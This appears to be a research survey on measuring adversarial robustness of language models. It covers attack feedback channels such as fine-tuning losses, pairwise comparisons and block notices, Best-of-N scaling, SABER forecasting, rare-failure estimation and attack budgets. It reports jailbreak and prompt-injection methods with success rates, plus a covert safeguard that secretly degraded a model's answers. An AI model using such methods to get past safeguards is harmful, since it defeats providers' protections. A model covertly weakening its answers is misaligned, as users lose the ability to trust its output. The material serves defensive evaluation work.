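A provider can also withhold a number in one service and return it in another. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. The service reports the loss during training so customers can see whether the model is learning. This loss is much the same quantity GCG tries to lower.

Labunets and colleagues used Google's fine-tuning service in a way that left the model almost unchanged, so the reported losses described the original model. They used these losses to guide a search for stronger versions of 40 hand-written prompt injections against two Gemini models. As a control, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses. The table gives the average success rate.

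| Version of the injection | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search fed random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search fed the real losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The control gained 16 to 19 percentage points without any useful loss values. It still produced 45 versions of each text and kept the one that worked best on the model, so it benefited from repeated tries and from seeing the results. The real losses added about 21 points more, so on these models the loss values and the repeated tries contributed about equally.

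Each injection took 90 fine-tuning calls, and each call scored 1,000 candidate texts, so the search used 90,000 scores. The search took about 16 hours per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

Google changed the service in April 2025, about five months after the researchers reported the problem. It blocked the very small training steps that the attack relied on and set a minimum of four examples per batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. Customers can still see whether training is working, but they have less control over it.

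### Full text

A human attacker can often work out how to improve a prompt from the text of the answer alone. The answer may comply in part, show that the model misunderstood the request, or identify the objectionable content, and each of these suggests what to change. In 2023, one of the researchers behind GCG spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack's suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. Newer models are harder to jailbreak. AI4I's adaptive search, which also worked from the models' answers, succeeded on only a small share of requests in 2026.

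Automated searches have more trouble with text because it doesn't include a numerical score. Two prompts can get identically worded refusals even if one came much closer to succeeding. A second model that assesses the replies, as in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, has to estimate how close the target came to complying, and its estimate may be wrong.

### The model's own comparisons

Zhang and colleagues' attack gives the target model two versions of an input and asks it which is more likely to produce the result the attacker wants, so the attack needs no second model.

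Asking for a rating doesn't work. A large open model, asked how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 100 that an image contained a dog, nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, so small improvements didn't show. Asking it to compare two images was much more reliable. It sometimes picked the worse one, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it failed to detect an improvement, which slowed the search but didn't send it in the wrong direction. A comparison returns only one bit, "better" or "worse", but that is enough for a step-by-step search.

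The jailbreak tests used the same 50 requests as before, with a budget of 200 queries for each. The success rates below are shares of these 50 requests.

| Target | Before the search | Search using probabilities | Search using comparisons | Mean queries, using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
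| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

Comparisons did at least as well as probabilities wherever both were available. On GPT-4.1 mini they did much better, although they carry less information. The researchers think the probability attack pushed so directly for an agreeable opening that it triggered the model's defences. As with gradient masking, the attack with more access did worse because it used that access poorly.

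The low query counts leave out much of the work, because every search started from a suffix template that earlier researchers had designed for the particular model. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template alone worked for more than half of the requests. The paper also describes the success rate as at least 98% on all models, but it was 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.

In a test of 56 prompt-injection cases, a search guided by comparisons raised the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 26.8% to 62.5%. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 75.0% of cases, while a search guided by probabilities succeeded in 76.8%. An attacker can therefore still get the feedback this kind of search needs when a provider returns only text.

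Zhang and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they compare inputs better. Their image tests support this within the Qwen family, where the success rate rose from 5.3% on the smallest model to 47.4% on the largest. The smallest model chose the first image regardless of the order. The pattern doesn't hold across generations. GPT-5 mini resisted the image attack better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Sonnet 3.5. Better safety training may outweigh the added vulnerability from comparing inputs better.

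### Refusals

An attacker always learns from a refusal that this version of the input failed, but a refusal can also end the search. In the jailbreak tests, GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare prompts, so the attack got no usable signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest training other models to refuse to give feedback that could guide an attack. This is difficult because people often have good reasons to ask a model which of two texts will work better.

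An attacker learns more from a refusal that includes a reason than from one that doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When a classifier blocks a request from a developer's program, the response includes a reason and a category. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead, and the user sees which one. Honest developers can use this information to reword the request or send it to another model, but it also lets an attacker know that a classifier caught the request, and on which topic.

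### Bare notices of blocking

When a service blocks a request, it reveals at least that it did so. This gives an attacker one bit per query, like a classifier's label, and the attacker can combine many such bits into a score, as Ilyas and colleagues did with image labels. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that pass-or-block answers can be enough to develop a jailbreak.

Many services now defend in several layers, typically an input filter, the model itself, and an output filter. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped a request can work on one layer at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline from open models. They broke it on 71% of clearly harmful requests when the attacker could see which component had blocked each query, and on 33% when the attack was developed on a stand-in pipeline. The 33% result still involved some feedback,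 since the attack had 40 tries per request and the testers had checked its strings against the target's components.

Both figures are for filters that McKenzie and colleagues set to block 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high. They also point out that Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 let users infer which layer had blocked a request. A provider could return the same notice whichever layer blocked the request, though differences in timing or wording might still reveal the layer. Developers would also find it harder to work out why a harmless request had failed.

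### Silence

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target depends on transfer. Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes with 388 harmful requests on commercial models they had not used in the search. A single suffix worked on 47.4% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. Trying up to four suffixes on each request raised these figures to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%, but the attacker then has to see whether each suffix worked.

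In the same experiments, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the surrogates continued to improve. The suffix was overfitting to the surrogates. An attacker who could test it on the target would know when to stop, but the decline could not be seen from the surrogate loss.

A jailbreaker always learns something from a chatbot's response, but the provider can hide the fact that a safeguard has acted. Anthropic briefly did this with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The original system card described a safeguard against helping to develop rival frontier models that would "not be visible to the user". Users could see an older model take over for requests about cybersecurity or biology, but Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier development, with hidden changes to the prompt or the model that made its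 answers less useful. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage", and that others said a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them it won't. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. In its revised system card of 11 June, Anthropic describes the same visible switch to an older model that it uses for the other topics.

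*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument for hiding feedback. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can cover a narrower range of requests and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers.

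This argument is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because Anthropic disclosed in the system card that the safeguard existed and was hiding its response to each query, not its design. How much protection this gave is uncertain. Anthropic's statement gave no attack success rates for either version, and an attacker who wanted working code could have noticed a problem by running it or comparing it with another model's code.

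The harm that a hidden safeguard does to honest users is easier to see. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that attackers can learn from a visible switch exactly what sets off the classifier, and quotes users who were already joking about which words to avoid. He still thinks hiding it was worse. If a safeguard secretly weakens 0.03% of answers, everyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning has reason to suspect it. He would rather have a visible safeguard that acts ten times as often. That seems right for a product that people rely on for their work, at least where the visible alternative is an answer from a slightly weaker model.

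Showing users when a classifier has acted also helps the provider find its own mistakes. Anthropic asked users to report harmless requests that its classifiers had flagged, which they can do only if they know about the flag. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

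## How does success grow with repeated attempts?

Suppose that every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds unless every attempt fails, so

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

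If p is 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 200 give 87%.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken in Gray Swan's coding test, so it can be used to check this formula. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking switched on, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario should break 1 − 0.997^200 = 45% of scenarios, or 18 of the 40, but the attacker broke only 7. Rounding does not explain the gap, since a rate of 0.25% would still predict 39%. If the formula held, a count this low would occur by chance in less than one in a thousand tests.

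An attempt-level rate of 0.3% means about 24 successes in 8,000 attempts, and all of them fell in seven of the 40 scenarios, at three or four each. The other 33 scenarios may simply have been harder, or the attacker may have kept trying variations on a few ideas, which tended to fail together wherever those ideas did not work. We cannot tell which from the two totals. But a stronger version of the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, broke 36 of the same 40 scenarios. At least 29 of the 33 unbroken scenarios were therefore breakable, and much of their apparent difficulty came from the limits of the first attacker.

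### Uneven odds and the power law

For a given average p, uneven odds always lower ASR@k when k is above 1, because a second success on a goal that has already fallen adds nothing. To see by how much, let p vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

Its average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density piles up near zero, which means that many goals are very hard. The share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this curve:

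1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k · p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the density add up to one.

In the simplest case, α = β = 1, every value of p is equally likely. The unbroken share after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so a tenth of the goals remain unbroken after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. If every goal had the average p of 50%, only one goal in 512 would remain unbroken after nine attempts.

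For other values and large k, the unbroken share is close to the power law C · k^(−α), where C depends on α and β but not on k. Doubling the number of attempts therefore multiplies the unbroken share by about 2^(−α), however many attempts the attacker has already made. With each doubling, the attacker breaks about 29% of the remaining goals if α = 0.5, and about 7% if α = 0.1.

Growth slows because attackers achieve the easy goals first, so the goals that remain are harder. Under the beta model, if k attempts at a goal have failed, the next one succeeds with probability α/(α + β + k), which falls as k grows. It falls because each failure is further evidence that the goal is a hard one, not because the goal itself has changed.

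A beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 33 matches both of Sonnet 5's totals. Under this distribution, the chance of success is 0.3% on the first attempt and 0.04% on an attempt that follows 200 failures. With 1,000 attempts per scenario, it predicts that the attacker would break 29% of scenarios, compared with 95% if every attempt had the same odds in every scenario. But two parameters can fit almost any two totals, so this fit illustrates the model without testing it. A model in which this attacker could never break most of the 33 scenarios would also fit, and it would predict hardly any growth with more attempts.

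### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The claim that jailbreak success follows a power law comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes random changes to a forbidden request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and sends one version after another until the model complies or the budget runs out. It uses the answers only to decide when to stop. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 78% of the requests and GPT-4o with 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41% when the limit was 100 versions, and with 0.6% when sent each request once, unaltered.

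Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b differ between models. When ASR@N is near 1, −log(ASR@N) is almost the same as the unbroken share, so this is the power law of the beta model in another form. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts for most models, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They came out consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest rates.

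In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that on each request in the Best-of-N data, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as expected, which is much faster than a power law. They proved that the average over requests follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, as it does in the beta distribution with α = b. A small group of requests with very low p is enough to slow the decline of the average.

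This also explains why success against Llama 3 8B was an exception, rising faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the budget, so no very hard requests remained to hold the average back. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and argues that small test sets caused the reported switch to exponential growth at large N. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the unbroken share has to fall exponentially. A power law is therefore a useful approximation over a range of budgets, but there is no reason to expect it to hold far beyond the range that has been tested.

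The variation in difficulty seems to come partly from the requests themselves. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts needed, the rankings for different models typically had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The ranking for a model with an added defence called circuit breaking correlated less with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5.

### Stopping at the first success

Best-of-N stops working on a request once it succeeds, as a real attacker would. This saves queries and still gives ASR@k for any k up to the limit, but it distorts the attempt-level success rate. For example, a tester might allow 100 attempts at each of two goals, one with a 50% chance of success per attempt and one that never breaks. If the tester uses all 200 attempts, about 25% succeed. If the tester stops at the first success, the easy goal takes two attempts on average and the hard one takes 100, so about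 1% succeed, even though the model and attack are the same.

Stopping early also increases the effect of errors by the judge, the program that decides whether an answer is harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will report a success on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts even if the model never complies. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand. When they overruled the judge, they counted the request as a failure, although the search had already stopped and further attempts might have succeeded. They think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off.

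A tester who keeps going can get more from the same data. If s of M stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random k of them contain at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M. With 3 successes in 200 attempts, this gives an ASR@50 of 58% for that goal. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) pairs this estimate with the expected position of the first success, (M + 1)/(s + 1), which here is about the 50th attempt. The formula cannot go beyond M, so predicting 1,000 attempts from 100 requires a model of the goals that have not yet fallen.

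### SABER

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers such a model. Its method, SABER, assumes that p follows a beta distribution across goals and that attempts at the same goal are independent. Each attempt consists of the attacker's text, the target's answer and the judge's verdict, all of which can vary.

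The tester makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes. SABER then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. It does not treat the observed share of successes as the true p, so a goal with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a p of one in 1,000. Finally, it extends the curve from the last measured point:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

For example, Best-of-N-style random edits against GPT-4.1 mini gave α = 0.37. With that exponent, 43% (0.1^0.37) of the goals still unbroken after 100 attempts should remain unbroken after 1,000.

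Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models with two judges. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model that rewrites requests. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts. The table shows the results with one of the judges. The last column gives a simple estimate that treats each request's observed success rate as its exact p.

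| Attack | Target | α | Measured ASR@1000 | SABER | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.16 | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random edits | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.37 | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random edits | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.99 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

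Over all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple estimate. The simple estimate is too low because it gives any goal with no successes so far a zero chance of success in later attempts.

SABER can also run in reverse. Budget@τ is the number of attempts needed to break a share τ of the goals:

Budget@τ ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

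Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per goal to predict how many attempts would be needed for 95% success in three cases. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. These are good predictions, but the largest true value was less than two and a half times the number of attempts already made.

Longer extrapolations are much more fragile, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/α. ADV-LLM broke 75.2% of requests on GPT-4.1 mini within 1,000 attempts. With α at 0.16, the formula puts the budget for 95% at about 22 million attempts. With α at 0.18, it would be about 7 million. A small α thus means slow growth and large budgets. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite in one passage, but their formulas and results agree with this reading.)

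The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had observed success rates near 0 or 1. The model also implies that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal, since it gives no weight to p = 0. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the goals is unbreakable and success levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate from a small test, because 100 straight failures are almost as likely when p is one in 10,000 as when it is zero.

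The evidence comes from one set of 159 requests and two models that were not the most advanced of their time, and the remaining forecasting errors tend to be underestimates. The choice of judge mattered more than the average forecasting error. For random edits against Llama-3.1-8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. The fitted α and β are specific to the combination of attack, target, judge and list of goals, so they need to be measured again for a new filter or attacker.

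Testers with a fixed number of queries may do better by spreading them across many goals. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

### Attackers who learn, and attempts that repeat

SABER and the power-law fits describe blind repetition, in which the attacker's approach stays the same after a failure. For an attacker who learns, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, and

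ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k),

where each p is the chance that an attempt succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. If p starts at 1% and feedback raises it by one percentage point each time, ten attempts succeed 43% of the time, compared with 9.6% for blind repetition.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compared attackers who choose from a stock of known jailbreaks. With the 60 most effective removed, attackers who used past results to choose succeeded in about 50% of cases on average over 15 models, and an attacker who chose at random succeeded in about 20%. Learning does not always produce steady growth, however. AI4I's adaptive search either succeeded within a revision or two or failed. A success curve measured with attackers who learn is therefore a poor guide to attackers who choose at random, and vice versa.

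Some blind attempts are also more useful than others. In the Best-of-N experiments, random edits worked 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the same text 500 times, depending on the model. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that repeated attempts differ only if the attacker's text or the target's response varies at random. It recommends reporting the number of distinct responses per goal as a share of the number of attempts. If 200 attempts produce five distinct responses, the tester has learned little more than they would have from five attempts.

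Collecting more successful attacks, even distinctly worded ones, does not always help train a more resistant model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) studied two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which developers can use to collect prompt injections and then train an agent to resist them. Both attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning and tested both copies with three new attacks. Under the most successful new attack on each copy, the one trained on PISmith's collection obeyed the attacker in 47.5% of the test tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's did so in 27.5%.

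Their explanation is that an attacker rewarded only for success finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, and then reuses it. Both programs had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured differences in wording, so new phrasing or irrelevant text could satisfy them. To measure variety of method, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then checked how well the list explained attacks from other sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. An attacker they rewarded for new strategies reached about 0.6.

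There is less evidence that duplicates weakened the defence than that there were many duplicates. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had picked tasks that simple attacks could already break. The researchers made three further comparisons, using another model and another training method. In these, the two collections differed by only one or two tasks, and in one the larger collection gave the better defence.

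Duplicate attempts raise ASR@k less than independent ones do. As an extreme case, suppose an attacker has five strategies, each with a 10% chance of working on a new target, and wording makes no difference. Then 200 attempts using those strategies have a 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% chance of at least one success, the same as trying each strategy once. A tester who counted them as 200 independent attempts would expect near-certain success. In practice wording makes some difference, so the effective number of independent attempts lies between the number of strategies and the total number of attempts.

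### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

A deployed model may answer more queries in a day than any test could include. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. This can happen without a persistent attacker, because the queries can come from a million different people.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. When each model gave its single most likely answer, an automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3% for Olmo-3-7B. With 10,000 random samples per request, the judge found at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo. A judge's rare mistakes add up over so many samples,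 but Olmo's 17.9% limits how many there can have been, at least on that model.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then estimated the original model's rate with a weighted average, in which each harmful answer was weighted by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so it is mainly a tool for developers.

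In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a large deployment would be to produce a given harmful output. Each query has its own probability p of producing that output, and a larger sample of queries will usually include one with a higher p. They converted p into the score −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, each tenfold increase in the number of queries should raise the top score by about the same amount. Jones and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

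They tried this on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but a developer can still use the forecast to judge whether to expect a failure once a week or once in several years. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

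The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model's responses, a case their experiments did not cover. They checked the forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The method is better suited to estimating accidental failures and crude misuse than to predicting what a determined attacker could achieve.

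### When no attack succeeds

If none of n attempts succeeds, the best single estimate of p is zero, but p could be higher. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

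In Gray Swan's coding test, Claude Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests because a classifier rerouted the rest. None of the attacks on those 369 succeeded, so the upper limit on the per-attempt success rate, p, is 3/369, or 0.8%. If p were 0.8% in every scenario, 200 attempts would still break 80% of scenarios. With the stronger attacker, the model itself answered 2,826 requests and again no attack succeeded, which lowers the limit on p to 0.11% and the corresponding ASR@200 to 19%.

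Even these limits are too optimistic if the attempts resemble one another, because the rule is valid only for independent attempts. One remedy is to count scenarios instead of attempts. In Anthropic's browser test, with the product's strongest safeguards on, all ten attempts failed in each of the 110 scenarios. Treating these as 1,100 independent attempts gives an upper limit of 0.27% per attempt. Counting 110 scenarios gives an upper limit of 2.7% for ASR@10, and this holds however the ten attempts at one scenario are related. That limit applies to scenarios and attacks like the ones tested, and the attacks came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7.

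The rule also implies that showing a failure is very rare takes a very large number of attempts. To put an upper limit of one in a million on p, a tester would need three million independent attempts without a success.

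## What should a budget count?

Counting attempts gives each one the same weight, though they can differ in effort, computing time and risk. One attempt may be a ready-made template that takes no effort to send, while another may need 128 trial runs on a graphics processor or an afternoon of an expert's time. The attacker may also lose their account because of an attempt. Researchers have used at least six units for an attacker's budget, and each reflects a limit that only some attackers face.

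| Unit | Limit it represents | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target | Quotas, risk of detection | Practice elsewhere, work on templates |
| Calls to the attacker's own models | Cost of running or renting a helper model | Size of that model, exposure to the target's provider |
| Computation | Hardware and energy | Risk of detection, skill, who pays |
| Flagged queries | Accounts lost to bans | Volume of harmless-looking queries |
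| Money | The attacker's funds | Skill, time, changes in price |
| Expert hours | Scarce skill | Queries, automation, special access |

### Calls to the target and to other models

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published jailbreak attacks under shared limits of up to 100 calls to the target per request. Every response the target generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked answers and warm-up rounds. The search stops at the first success.

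The limit can change which attack looks stronger. TAP, one of the attacks, uses a helper model to grow a tree of candidate prompts and prune the weak ones. In a test of 200 harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% within five calls, while Best-of-N, the random-edit attack, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

That final lead is only nine requests, and He and colleagues warn against reading small gaps as rankings. Averaged over five target models, Best-of-N had a larger lead at 100 calls, 81.3% to 70.3%, but that lead came from two open models by OpenAI on which TAP did badly. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, 85.0% to 54.5%. The number of calls Best-of-N needs to overtake TAP therefore depends on the target, and on some targets Best-of-N may never overtake it.

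Other attacks also changed rank with the number of calls. PAIR uses a helper model to rewrite the prompt based on each reply. Averaged over the same five models on a second set of requests, it ranked last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. On three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), TAP had an average success rate of 35.0% at 20 calls, compared with 7.0% for Best-of-N.

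He et al. give three reasons for counting calls to the target model. Every black-box jailbreak has to make these calls, whereas only some use a helper model. Providers limit them and may act against accounts that send repeated harmful requests. Anyone running the test can also count them exactly, even when the target is a closed commercial model.

A budget that counts only calls to the target leaves out work done before those calls. The ReNeLLM attack, for example, has a helper model rewrite the request, uses a separate filter to check that the new version is still harmful, and rewrites it again if the check fails. It was the strongest attack at every budget on the five older models, with an average success rate of 40.4% at one call and 99.4% at 100. The table shows how many target and helper calls four attacks needed on Llama-3.1-8B. Target calls are the smallest limit at which the attack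 reached the given success rate, and helper calls are the average per request under that limit.

| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Helper calls for 60% | Target calls for 90% | Helper calls for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.46 | 4 | 30.34 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.59 | 89 | 58.53 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.48 | 82 | 19.97 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.14 | Not reached | Not reached |

The helper in these tests was an open model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor. Ten extra calls to it take little compute, so on a monitored service ReNeLLM's saving in target calls would probably matter more. That may not hold for an attacker who needs a large commercial model as a helper, because its provider charges for calls and may monitor them too.

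Neither count includes human preparation. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that present a request as a programming task, needs no helper model. One template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B with a single call each, but the budget excludes the work of inventing and testing it. He et al. acknowledge this limit and note that counting target calls also leaves out the length and price of each call.

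### Computation

Cryptographers describe the strength of a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network, using the approximation

C ≈ 2NL,

where N is the number of parameters in a model and L the number of tokens it processes. An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 300 tokens uses about 4.8 trillion operations, or 4.8 TFLOPs. The total for an attack includes the target, any helper model, any gradients, and the judge that grades each answer.

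Each attack could take up to ten steps per request. The risk-compute curve plots, for each number of steps, the average computation per request against the share of requests broken so far. The main summary of the curve, compute-to-50%-risk, is the average computation at the first step where the attack has broken at least half of the requests. If the attack never reaches half within ten steps, the value is infinite.

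The table shows their results for Tulu 3 DPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (gradients) | 521.2 TFLOPs | 52% |
| PAIR (iterative rewriting) | 79.9 TFLOPs | 75% |
| JailBroken (random choice of templates) | 40.9 TFLOPs | 67% |

PAIR broke the most requests in ten steps, but templates needed only half as much computation as PAIR to break half the requests. GCG needed about 13 times as much as templates, because each of its steps computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate suffixes on the target. A budget of ten steps therefore gave GCG far more computation than the others. It was still a small budget for GCG, which evaluated 1,280 candidates in this test, compared with 256,000 at its usual settings. Its 52% success rate is thus a poor guide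 to what a patient white-box attacker could achieve.

The unit also affects comparisons between models. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on the largest of three Qwen2.5 models as on the smallest (399.7 TFLOPs versus 20.0). But the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each run through it takes about 15 times as much computation. Much of the apparent gain in robustness is therefore the extra computation needed to run a bigger model. The largest model was still more robust when measured in steps, since GCG's success within ten steps was 73%, compared with 99% on the smallest.

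For templates, the computation rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, partly because the total includes a judge with 8 billion parameters. On the smallest target, which has half a billion parameters, grading the answers takes most of the computation. An attacker who reads the answers personally would not need the judge.

### Can computation serve as a common unit?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that counting queries gives equal weight to very different steps, while counting FLOPs measures gradients, rewriting and templates in the same unit. The total doesn't depend on the hardware, and a tester who knows the relevant rates can convert it into energy, processor time or money. They acknowledge that a FLOP count leaves out practical constraints such as memory speed and how much of the work can run in parallel.

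He and colleagues object that these costs aren't interchangeable. Two attacks with the same total cost may differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the target's provider. An outsider also can't measure the computation inside a closed model, whose size is usually secret.

Which paper has the better case depends on where the target runs. When attackers have downloaded a model, nobody limits or monitors their calls, and they pay for all the computation, so FLOPs are the natural unit. On a hosted service, the provider runs the target, and the attacker pays per token and risks losing an account. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models and left closed frontier models to future work.

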